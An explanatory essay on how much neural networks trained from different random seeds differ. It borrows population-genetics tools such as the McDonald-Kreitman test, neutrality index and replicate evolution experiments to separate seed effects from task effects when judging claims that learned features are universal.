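# Variation across random seeds as a baseline for claims of universal learned features

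## Random seeds, learned features and claims of universality

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually changes them until the function does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Because the starting weights are random, two training runs on the same task end with different weights, though usually with about the same performance. It is much less obvious whether they end with the same internal workings. The claim that they do is called universality.

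In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made what they called a first attempt to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. The accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%, so for most purposes the four were interchangeable. For each unit in the first layer of one network, they then searched another network for the unit whose responses to the same images correlated with it best. Some units had a match with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best match reached only about 0.3. The two networks therefore shared part of what they had learned, but the rest had no close match in any single unit. It is hard to know what such partial agreement is evidence of.

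### What a seed sets, and what it leaves alone

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. A program expands the seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. This sequence mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The experimenter sets the rest, including the data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights). *Seed variation* refers to the differences between networks that share all of these settings but have different seeds.

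*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Including the original, each size has ten runs with different seeds but the same code, data and training settings. A new seed changes slightly more than the order of the data. The training software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so the seed also affects which documents are joined together.

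One seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order, but experimenters can separate them. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports runs with every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of data-order seeds, where the weight seeds set only the final layer. Varying either one alone produced nearly as much spread in performance as varying both. The two can also interact. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language-model-style networks that differed only in seed, then trained each one further on a new task. After the original training, all 278 were within 5% of one another in loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their accuracy on unfamiliar cases of the new task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park also recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten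 runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other weights, so a good score came from the particular combination of the two.

A new seed also randomizes less than one might think. Pythia-160M, the version with 160 million parameters, stores its weights in 148 blocks, or tensors. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), only 50 of them start at random values; the other 98 start out identical whatever the seed. (This counts blocks, not individual weights.)

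Conversely, the same seed does not guarantee the same network. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for a widely used training library, warns that results may differ between software releases, between platforms, and between CPU and GPU, even with identical seeds. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports an accidental example from the Pythia suite. Some of the suite's models were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights, but they turned out to share both its initial weights and its data order, which makes them imperfect reruns of the same model. Even so, by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models with a different data order.

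### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in a neuron, a direction or a subspace of its activations. A neuron, or unit, is one element of a layer. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is the space that several directions span.

The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1. In an early layer, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Using artificial curves, the researchers confirmed that each neuron fired only near its preferred orientation, and hardly at all for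 straight lines or sharp corners. They also built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond when the layer below detects windows in the upper part of an image patch and wheels in the lower part. The circuit consists of the window, wheel and car features and the weights that connect them.

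Some neurons respond to unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping combinations of neurons (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*). If this is right, examining neurons one at a time will miss many features, and researchers need another way to find the directions that represent them.

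A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to express each pattern of activations in another network as a sum of a few directions, picked from a long learned list called a dictionary. Researchers treat each direction in the dictionary as a candidate feature.

An SAE also starts from random weights, so it has a seed of its own. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) isolates the effect of this seed by training SAEs with the same data and settings but different seeds, then estimating how often each feature recurs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of directions had a match under a second SAE seed when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. Some of the apparent difference between two language models' features may therefore come from the SAEs.

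There is no settled definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive", and their own definition, a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, is stricter than the one above. Any count of shared features depends on which definition one uses.

### Different weights, same function

Before asking whether two networks learned different things, one has to set aside a kind of difference that means nothing at all. Take a network with one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies *x* by an incoming weight, adds a constant (its bias), and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The output is the sum of the three activations, each multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight:

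f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + a₃·max(0, w₃x + b₃)

Here are two weight files for this network. Each cell gives a unit's incoming weight *w*, bias *b* and outgoing weight *a*.

| Position in the layer | File A (w, b, a) | File B (w, b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 3 | −1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 3 |
| 3 | −1, 3, 2 | 2, −1, −1 |

File B lists the same units as file A in a different order, so all nine numbers differ when compared position by position. At *x* = 2, the activations in file A are 2, 3 and 1, and the output is 3·2 − 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. In file B, the activations are 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 2·1 + 3·2 − 1·3 = 5. The outputs agree at every other *x* as well, because both are sums of the same three terms. The outgoing weights must move with their units. If they stayed in file A's order while the units were reordered, the output at *x* = 2 would be 7.

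Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this kind of change a symmetry, meaning a change that alters the parameters but leaves the output the same for every possible input. Three units can be ordered in six ways, and the 96 units in the first layer of Li and colleagues' image classifiers can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁰ ways. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for reordering and describes a second symmetry for units like those above. Doubling such a unit's incoming weight and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged.

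Comparing two weight files number by number reveals almost nothing about whether the networks differ, because unit 12 in one run has no special relation to unit 12 in the next. Li and colleagues therefore paired units by their responses to images rather than their positions. The low correlations they found are interesting because reordering alone would have given every unit a perfect match. Reordering can't explain the spread in Yang and Park's scores either.

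### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues put universality forward as the last of three claims about neural networks, in the form "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They labelled all three speculative, and described their evidence for this one as anecdotal. The wording leaves open how analogous is analogous enough. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the claim in two:

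- **Strong universality** is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits.
- **Weak universality** is the claim that networks follow shared principles but implement them in features and circuits that differ, somewhat arbitrarily, from run to run.

Much of research practice depends on which of these is true. If strong universality holds, the findings of a careful study of one network apply to all networks like it, and Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" to which every laboratory adds entries. If even weak universality fails, they thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year. If only weak universality holds, the principles carry over between networks but the particular features may not, so a researcher who has worked out a mechanism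 in one network still has to show that the next network has it.

Most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single point in its training, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Someone who finds a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2 typically doesn't know whether a second training run would produce it too. Their example is the claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. If different neurons do this in a model trained from another seed, the claim is true of one trained model but is little evidence about language models in general.

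Variation across seeds matters more when people study a network to learn about something else. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) considers a language model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model might reflect how the disease works, or it might be one of several arrangements that fit the data equally well. The paper argues that nobody should treat the circuit as a definitive account of the disease until it has appeared under several seeds.

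A feature that recurs across several seeds is not necessarily *task-fixed*. A task-fixed feature recurs across seeds, architectures and optimizers because the task requires or strongly favours it, and it would change if the task did. Even if a feature appears in ten runs out of ten, those runs also shared an architecture, an optimizer and a dataset, and any of these could have produced the recurrence.

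Now suppose the feature appears in four runs out of ten, and all ten perform equally well. The task can then be done to that standard without the feature, so the feature looks *contingent*, meaning that whether it appears depends on the seed or some other choice that the task does not dictate. This inference is the firmer of the two, but it assumes that the feature is missing from the other six runs. It may be present there in a form that the comparison failed to recognize, perhaps spread over several units.

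When a feature recurs in every run, or in only some, what follows about its cause? Population geneticists face a similar problem when they use the variation within a species to interpret its differences from other species. Among people who study neural networks there are roughly three positions:

- The task fixes the features, so separate runs arrive at the same ones, as Olah and colleagues suspect.
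- Several solutions work, and the seed chooses among them, which is how Chughtai and colleagues read their experiments on small networks that learn group operations.
- One abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions, so that runs which disagree neuron by neuron still agree at a high enough level of description.

The last two can both count as weak universality, but they differ in how much the solutions have in common. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence for each. In one study of language models, the high-level mechanisms stayed the same while the participating neurons fluctuated. In several other settings, the high-level mechanisms themselves varied widely.

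## Comparing variation within a task with differences between tasks

Suppose a network trained on photographs of animals has a feature that a network trained on photographs of vehicles lacks. The difference in task may explain this, but so may the difference in seed, since two networks trained on the same animal photographs from different seeds would not match perfectly either. To tell which, we need to know how much networks vary when the task stays the same. Geneticists face a similar problem when they compare species. In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman published a test that uses the variation within species as a baseline for the differences between them.

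### Neutral theory

A mutation starts in one individual and may spread through the species over generations. It is fixed once every member has it. Natural selection can fix a mutation, but so can chance. Trott illustrates this in *Are Neutral Models Useful?* with a jar of ten red and ten blue marbles. You pick a marble at random, note its colour, put it back, and add a marble of that colour to a second jar. After twenty picks, the second jar might hold twelve blue marbles and eight red ones. If you fill a third jar from the second in the same way, blue starts with a majority. After enough jars, only one colour is left, although neither was better than the other. Geneticists call this random drift.

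Before the 1960s, biologists expected most variants of a protein to be under strong selection. As Pritchard (2023) recounts in *Natural Selection III*, a chapter of a textbook on the human genome, that view changed after Lewontin and Hubby's surprising estimate in 1966 that between a quarter and a third of the genes in one fruit-fly species varied from fly to fly. To explain this, Motoo Kimura's neutral theory proposed that most of the variation within species, and most of the molecular differences between them, consists of mutations that drifted because they made little or no difference to survival. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024) stress in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate* that the theory still allows for selection. Its supporters accept that many mutations are harmful and are removed by selection, and that a few are beneficial, but they think the beneficial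 ones make up only a small part of the differences between species.

The theory gives a definite baseline. In a population of N individuals, each with two copies of every gene, there are 2N copies of any given position in the DNA. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, then 2Nμ new mutations appear at that position every generation. A neutral mutation begins as one copy among 2N and has the same chance as any other copy of taking over, which is 1/(2N). Neutral mutations therefore become fixed at a rate of

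2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

per generation, whatever the size of the population. Two species that separated T generations ago should differ by about 2μT changes per neutral position, because both lineages have been accumulating changes since then.

A baseline like this can overturn an explanation that looks obvious. In Trott's example, from language, short words tend to have more meanings than long ones. But when Trott and Bergen generated artificial vocabularies that followed only a language's sound patterns, the short words in them had even more meanings than real short words do. This undercuts the explanation that speakers settled on the arrangement because it is efficient. Any pressure on real vocabularies may well be toward giving short words fewer meanings.

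### The McDonald-Kreitman test

DNA specifies a protein in groups of three letters, each of which stands for an amino acid. Several groups can stand for the same amino acid. CCC and CCG both stand for proline, so a mutation from one to the other is *synonymous*. A mutation from CCC to GCC replaces proline with alanine and is *nonsynonymous*. Synonymous changes don't alter the protein, so geneticists use them as a neutral class, a set of changes known not to affect fitness, with which they can compare other changes.

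Differences between species can be used to estimate λ, the fraction of nonsynonymous mutations that are neutral, if the rest are harmful enough for selection to remove them all. Two species should then differ by 2μT changes per synonymous site and 2λμT per nonsynonymous site, so the ratio of the second to the first is λ. This ratio averages about 0.14 across human genes. But beneficial mutations also raise it. In an example of Pritchard's, 20% of nonsynonymous mutations are neutral and another 1% improve fitness by 0.1% in a population of 10,000, which gives a ratio of 0.4. A gene with 40% neutral nonsynonymous mutations and no beneficial ones would have the same ratio, so differences between species alone can't distinguish the two cases.

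Variation within a species can. A beneficial mutation spreads quickly, so a sample of living individuals will seldom catch one partway. Neutral mutations wander for much longer, and at any moment many of them are present in only part of the population. Polymorphism, the variation within a species, therefore reflects λ with little contribution from beneficial mutations. Divergence, the fixed differences between species, includes both neutral and beneficial changes. In *Adaptive Protein Evolution at the Adh Locus in Drosophila*, McDonald and Kreitman (1991) built a test on this contrast:

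1. Sequence one gene in several individuals of each species.
2. Find the positions that vary. A position counts as a fixed difference if all members of one species have one letter and all members of the other have another. It counts as a polymorphism if members of the same species differ.
3. Label each change as synonymous or nonsynonymous.
4. Work out the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes, once for the fixed differences and once for the polymorphisms. If the changes are all neutral, the two ratios should be equal.

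They tried it on *Adh*, the gene for the enzyme alcohol dehydrogenase, in three species of fruit fly. Pritchard reproduces the counts:

| | Fixed between species | Polymorphic within species |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |

The ratio is 7/17, or about 0.41, for the fixed differences and 2/42, or about 0.05, for the polymorphisms. (Pritchard's table labels these figures as the percentage of changes that are nonsynonymous. The actual percentages are 29% and 5%.) Write D for fixed differences, P for polymorphisms, and n and s for nonsynonymous and synonymous. The neutrality index is

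NI = (Pn/Ps) / (Dn/Ds) = (2/42) / (7/17) ≈ 0.12

A value of 1 is what neutral theory predicts. A value below 1 means a surplus of nonsynonymous fixed differences, and a value above 1 means a surplus of nonsynonymous polymorphisms. The estimated adaptive share, which is the fraction of nonsynonymous fixed differences that selection drove to fixation, is

α = 1 − NI ≈ 0.88

If everything were neutral, 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with about 17 × 2/42 ≈ 0.8 nonsynonymous ones. There were 7, so roughly 6.2 of the 7 are surplus, a proportion of 0.88. A discrepancy this large would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.006), but the 0.88 is uncertain because it depends on just two nonsynonymous polymorphisms. With five, it would have been 0.71.

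Kreitman had already published a related test with Hudson and Aguadé in 1987. The HKA test, as it is now known, compares regions of DNA instead of kinds of change. If two regions are neutral and one mutates twice as fast as the other, it should have twice the polymorphism and twice the divergence, so the ratio of polymorphism to divergence should be the same in both. A region with ordinary divergence but very little polymorphism departs from this expectation, possibly because a beneficial mutation recently swept through the species and carried a single version of the whole region with it.

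### How the test can mislead

The formula for α assumes that a nonsynonymous mutation is either neutral, beneficial, or so harmful that it never becomes common. Mildly harmful mutations violate this assumption because they can persist in a population for a while, though they seldom become fixed. They add to Pn without adding much to Dn, which lowers α. Messer and Petrov (2012) measured this effect in *The McDonald-Kreitman Test and its Extensions under Frequent Adaptation*, using simulated chromosomes for which they knew the true rate of adaptation. Their estimates were far below the true rate, even when they discarded every polymorphism with a frequency below 50%.

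The test can err in the other direction too. Drift fixes more mildly harmful mutations in a small ancestral population, and Pritchard warns that this can distort the results. The test also assumes that selection pressures stay constant. *Fluctuating selection models and McDonald-Kreitman type analyses* (2013) shows that fluctuating pressures can produce apparent evidence of adaptation, although the mutations behind it tend to be beneficial on average over their lifetimes.

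Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021) make the most sweeping criticism in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*. They ran the McDonald-Kreitman test and PAML, a method that looks for adaptation using only the differences between species, on the genomes of fruit flies and of *Arabidopsis*, a genus of small flowering plants. In their simulations, PAML picked out at least 83% of the genes that the McDonald-Kreitman test did, so the lists from real genomes would be expected to overlap heavily too. Since a single gene often has too few changes to test, they merged neighbouring genes into groups of 20 to 30. The lists of merged genes overlapped about as much as two unrelated lists would, with both methods picking the same 10.0% of the fruit-fly groups, against 10.1% expected by chance, and the same 2.0% of the plant groups, against 2.1%.

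The paper's abstract makes the same claim about individual genes, but the paper's own counts don't support it. The two methods agreed more often than expected by chance, but not by much. In fruit flies they agreed on 9 genes, where chance would give about 5, and in plants they agreed on 14, where chance would give between 5 and 6. With a more lenient threshold, they agreed on 91 fruit-fly genes, where chance would give 54.

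Chen and colleagues think the reason is that selection removes harmful mutations more strongly in some species than in others. The per-site ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous variation is 0.152 within *Arabidopsis thaliana* and 0.248 within its relative *A. lyrata*. For differences between the two species, the ratio is 0.184. If α is calculated using variation within *A. thaliana*, it is 1 − 0.152/0.184, or about 0.17. Using variation within *A. lyrata* gives about −0.35, which is no evidence of adaptation. The same problem could arise with networks. If runs vary much more on one task than on another, the conclusion drawn from a difference between the tasks may depend on which task provides the baseline.

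### Sorting features by seed and by task

In networks, variation between seeds within one task corresponds to polymorphism, and a consistent difference between networks trained on different tasks to divergence. Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks on each of two tasks, keeps everything else the same, and records which features each network has. A feature can then show one of four patterns. The counts below are invented.

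| Pattern | Runs with the feature, task 1 | Runs with the feature, task 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same across seeds, changes with the task | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Task-fixed |
| Same across seeds and tasks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Comes from the architecture, the optimizer or data common to both tasks |
| Varies across seeds, and its frequency depends on the task | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Biased by the task, not fixed |
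| Varies across seeds, with the same frequency on both tasks | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Contingent |

If the experimenter had used only task 1, the features in the top two rows would have looked identical, since each appeared in ten runs out of ten. De Jong and colleagues make a similar point about genetics, where people often treat evidence against pure chance as evidence for positive selection. Ruling out chance shows only that some kind of selection occurred, and it may have been the kind that removes harmful mutations. Likewise, a feature that appears too regularly to be an accident of the seed may do so because of the optimizer, or because some blocks of weights start out identical under every seed, as most do in Pythia-160M.

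The choice of tasks also affects the result. Two tasks involving photographs may both require edge detectors, which would then appear in the second row even though each task requires them. A more distant task, such as recognizing speech, might separate the edge detectors from what the architecture contributes. But the more distant the task, the harder it is to tell whether a feature in one network is the same as a feature in the other. Geneticists have a similar problem with species that separated long ago, because a position in the DNA may have changed several times, and the later changes hide the earlier ones.

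Changing the task usually means changing the data, and a network that was never trained on a picture of a wheel won't have a wheel detector, whatever its task. To isolate the effect of the task, an experimenter could use the same pictures with different labels, for example by training some networks to classify objects by shape and others by colour. Even then, a feature in the top row is only shown to be task-fixed for the one architecture and optimizer used, and testing the full claim requires runs with others.

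A biased feature could also have come out differently in any particular run, but unlike the features in the bottom row, its odds depend on the task. Ten runs per task are hardly enough to establish this. If a feature were equally likely on both tasks, Fisher's exact test gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least as wide as 8 of 10 runs on one task and 3 of 10 on the other.

This table is not a McDonald-Kreitman test, because it has no neutral class. Nobody appears to have published such a test on networks that differ in seed, although the search was limited. The underlying comparison does appear in software testing. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) addresses how to decide whether someone has altered a training procedure. The same procedure yields a different network for each seed, so comparing one network from each version wouldn't settle the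 question. The framework therefore compares sets of networks from the two versions. One such test compares their accuracy on a set of test inputs, but in principle it could compare whether a feature is present.

### Dividing up the variance

Many properties of a network are matters of degree, and for these one can split the variance instead of sorting features into rows. Let x be a measurement on the network trained on task i with seed j, and write it as

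xᵢⱼ = m + tᵢ + sᵢⱼ

where m is the overall average, tᵢ is a shift common to all runs on task i, and sᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the individual run. If the shifts have variance V(task) and the individual remainders have variance V(seed), the task's share is

V(task) / (V(task) + V(seed))

Here is an invented example, in which x is the percentage of units in the first layer that respond to colour.

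| Task | Four seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 24, 22, 26 | 23 |
| B | 30, 34, 28, 32 | 31 |
| C | 24, 30, 26, 28 | 27 |

The variance between seeds is 6.67 within each task, and the variance of the three task averages is 16. Some of that 16 comes from the seeds. Each average is taken over only four seeds, so the averages would have a variance of 6.67/4, or about 1.67, even if the task had no effect. Subtracting this leaves 14.33 for the task, and the task's share of the total variance is 14.33/(14.33 + 6.67), or 68%.

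The calculation would be impossible with one seed per task, because there would be no way to divide the variance of the three numbers between task and seed. Anyone who compares one network trained on one task with one network trained on another has the same problem.

The same formula applies to features that are either present or absent. If we treat the counts in the earlier table as true frequencies, the task accounts for all the variance of the task-fixed feature, about 25% of the variance of the biased one, and none of the variance of the contingent one. The feature present in all twenty runs has no variance, so the formula gives zero over zero. The analysis therefore cannot detect a feature that comes from the architecture unless we also vary the architecture and add a variance term for it. The share of variance due to the task also depends on how different the chosen tasks are, so 68%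 would describe only these three tasks.

### Runs as replicate populations

The comparison with species fails on ancestry, because training runs inherit nothing from one another. A feature found in four of ten runs arose four separate times, whereas a variant carried by 40% of fruit flies most likely arose once and spread by inheritance. In one way, this makes recurrence across seeds more informative than a common variant within a species.

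It also removes the mechanism that the McDonald-Kreitman test relies on. Features don't spread from seed to seed, so none can reach fixation through drift or selection. Species have fixed neutral differences that remain however many individuals are sequenced, whereas a neutral difference between tasks can only be an accident of sampling. If a feature makes no difference on either task and appears in half of all runs, the chance that it appears in every run on one task and in no run on the other is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, with three seeds per task. With five seeds it is 0.2%.

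Runs that start from the same network may not stay similar. *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks that have only some of the possible connections between units. Five of these networks started with the same connections and were trained on images of handwritten digits with different seeds. By the next pass through the training data, their connections had already diverged.

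A better biological model for seeds is a set of replicate populations, which start from the same ancestor and evolve separately in identical conditions. The best-known example is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. According to the project's account, the fitness of the populations has followed very similar though not identical paths, which may not be too surprising because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes.

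Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, showed how to separate these three effects in evolving populations. They took bacteria from twelve populations that had lived on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and kept all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for another 1,000 generations. The change in the overall average measures adaptation. The spread among populations with the same founder measures chance, and any further spread between the twelve groups measures history. The populations reached similar levels of fitness regardless of founder. Cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, was affected much more clearly by chance and history.

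This design carries over to networks almost unchanged. One would take several networks already trained on a first task and train each on a new task under several seeds. The average change corresponds to adaptation, the spread among runs from the same starting network to chance, and the spread between starting networks to history. Yang and Park's networks can illustrate history, since they performed almost equally well after the original training but differed widely on the new task. Several later runs from each starting network are needed to measure how much of such a spread is due to chance in the later stage. For networks trained from scratch, the initial weights could correspond to history and the data order to chance.

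The contrast between fitness and cell size suggests caution in inferring that networks share features because they perform similarly. Perhaps the unmatched units in Li and colleagues' equally accurate image classifiers are like cell size, only weakly connected to what training rewards. They might also be parts of features that each network spreads over several units in its own way, in which case the comparison with cell size would be wrong.

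Blount and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that replicate populations often reach the same outcome when outcomes are defined broadly, for example by which genes change instead of which exact mutations occur. Those who think one abstract algorithm underlies different networks expect something similar. Blount and colleagues add that history matters more as lineages accumulate differences, and that selection then has less power to make them converge. If the same is true of networks, agreement between seeds of one architecture may be a poor guide to what a very different architecture would learn. How long ago that history occurred may also matter. Smith, Smith and colleagues report in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both recent and distant history influenced fitness, but only recent history did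 so predictably.

### What could serve as the neutral class

With enough independent runs, researchers can show that the task makes a difference without using a neutral class. A neutral class would still be useful for estimating how much a feature would vary between seeds if it had no effect on performance. Synonymous sites serve this purpose well in genetics because they are interspersed with nonsynonymous ones. Messer and Petrov explain that this protects the test against differences in mutation rate and ancestry across the genome. Synonymous changes aren't perfectly neutral, since some affect how a cell processes the gene, but the effects are usually weak.

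The obvious candidate for a neutral change in a network is a reordering of the units within a layer, which never changes the output and is in that respect more neutral than a synonymous mutation. But the order of the units is random to begin with, and is no more alike in two runs on the same task than in two runs on different tasks. Differences in order between seeds are therefore as large as they can be (Ps is at its maximum), and apart from sampling accidents there are no consistent differences in order between tasks (Ds is zero). The formula then gives α = 1 whatever the other counts are, as long as Dn and Ps aren't zero, which would mean attributing every consistent difference to the task.

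Reorderings are still useful for checking a method of comparison. If we shuffle a network's units and adjust the weights to match, any difference in features that the method finds between the result and the original must be an error. (It is less clear whether a rotation of the activations should count as polymorphism.) Rescaling a unit's weights while preserving the function provides a similar check. But many training runs include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours some scalings over others that compute exactly the same function.

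One could also call a feature neutral if removing it does no harm. This definition would cover features that differ in substance and not just in position, but it needs a threshold for how small a loss counts as none. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collects results of this kind for components that engineers designed, not for learned features. Of 568 experiments that removed a component from a network's architecture, 68% reduced performance, 19% made no real difference and 13% improved it. These proportions depend heavily on how the data are gathered. None of the experiments that Spiro selected by hand improved performance, whereas 15% of those extracted with a language model did.

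Testing features by removing them also raises the problem of mildly harmful mutations again. A feature that slightly reduces a network's performance might survive in some runs and not in others. If the threshold is too coarse to detect the reduction, the test counts the feature as neutral, and the baseline then includes variation that training partly suppresses.

An experimenter could instead add a neutral property to the data, for example by giving every photograph a random tint unrelated to its label. Some networks would develop features that respond to the tint, and these would arise in the same runs as the features of interest, much as synonymous sites lie among nonsynonymous ones. The variation in tint features between seeds would roughly indicate how much a feature varies when the label doesn't depend on it. Even these features might not be strictly neutral, because if the task involves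 colour, a network may need to represent the tint to correct for it.

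## The case that the task fixes the features

People who think the task fixes the features expect a new seed to make little difference to what a good network learns, because the data and the task allow few good solutions. They see whatever still varies between runs as either unimportant or a sign that the networks could be better.

### Matching units across seeds

Much of the later work builds on a study in which Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different seeds. The classifiers were close copies of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, and learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues found each unit's best match in another network, allowing several units to share the same match. They also paired the units one to one to maximize the total correlation.

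For most units in the first layer, both methods gave the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network represents the variation among human faces with six units and another uses five, one-to-one matching will give one of the six an almost unrelated partner.

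Matches became rarer in deeper layers. The share of units with no match correlated above 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

A unit without a match may still correspond to a group of units. To check this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted nearly as well as all 256. In the first layer, the average was 4.7, with some loss of accuracy. Using a separate clustering method, they also found groups with a recognizable subject, such as four units in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had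 learned different things there or the fitting procedure had failed.

Li and colleagues thought the early-layer units without a close counterpart were rare features that a network doesn't always learn. Features that did recur could still differ in average activation. A second-layer unit for horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two of the others averaged about 27.

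This gives some support to the view that the task fixes the features in the first two layers, but it is inconclusive for later layers. Even in the early layers, the networks often learned the same small subspace but spanned it with different units.

### Curve detectors and induction heads

Olah and colleagues distrusted correlation as evidence that two features are the same. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, even though the features differ in important ways. The researchers preferred to study a feature closely in one network and then look for it in others.

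"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which probably helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A few low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet.

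Olah and colleagues argue from plausibility that all features and circuits recur across networks. Researchers already accept that the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs will contain edge detectors. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for recurrence to stop at the first layer. If the same features recur in neighbouring layers, one would expect them to connect in the same way. Curve detectors, for example, take their input from simpler curve and line detectors and feed into detectors for circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues said that showing the same well-understood features form in many networks, with the same pattern of weights between them, would settle the question. They hadn't done this in 2020, and they left open whether the recurring low-level features were the exception or the rule.

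A second example comes from language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Most use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit of two heads in different layers that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned "Anna Kovacs" and has now reached "Anna" again, with each name a single token:

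1. When "Kovacs" first appeared, the head in the earlier layer attached to it the information that the previous token was "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", the head in the later layer searches for a token that followed "Anna" before. It finds "Kovacs" and raises the probability that "Kovacs" comes next.

The second of these is the induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it can't be a memorized list of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined it by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

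"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and abruptly. During the same short period, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never formed induction heads, which require attention heads in two layers. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability is mainly correlational.

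Induction heads are a good example for this view because it is easy to see why the task would favour them. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a model that can exploit repetition will make better predictions. But induction heads are defined by what they do on a test sequence, so two models can both have them while differing in where the heads are and in the weights that implement them.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

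*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim about whole representations, meaning the way a network's activations place inputs near to or far from one another. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

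Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by comparing neighbours. For each input, they found the *k* other inputs that each network represents most similarly. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share. If *k* is 10 and the networks share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. Reordering a network's units does not change the score. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model photographs from Wikipedia pages and the language model the captions.

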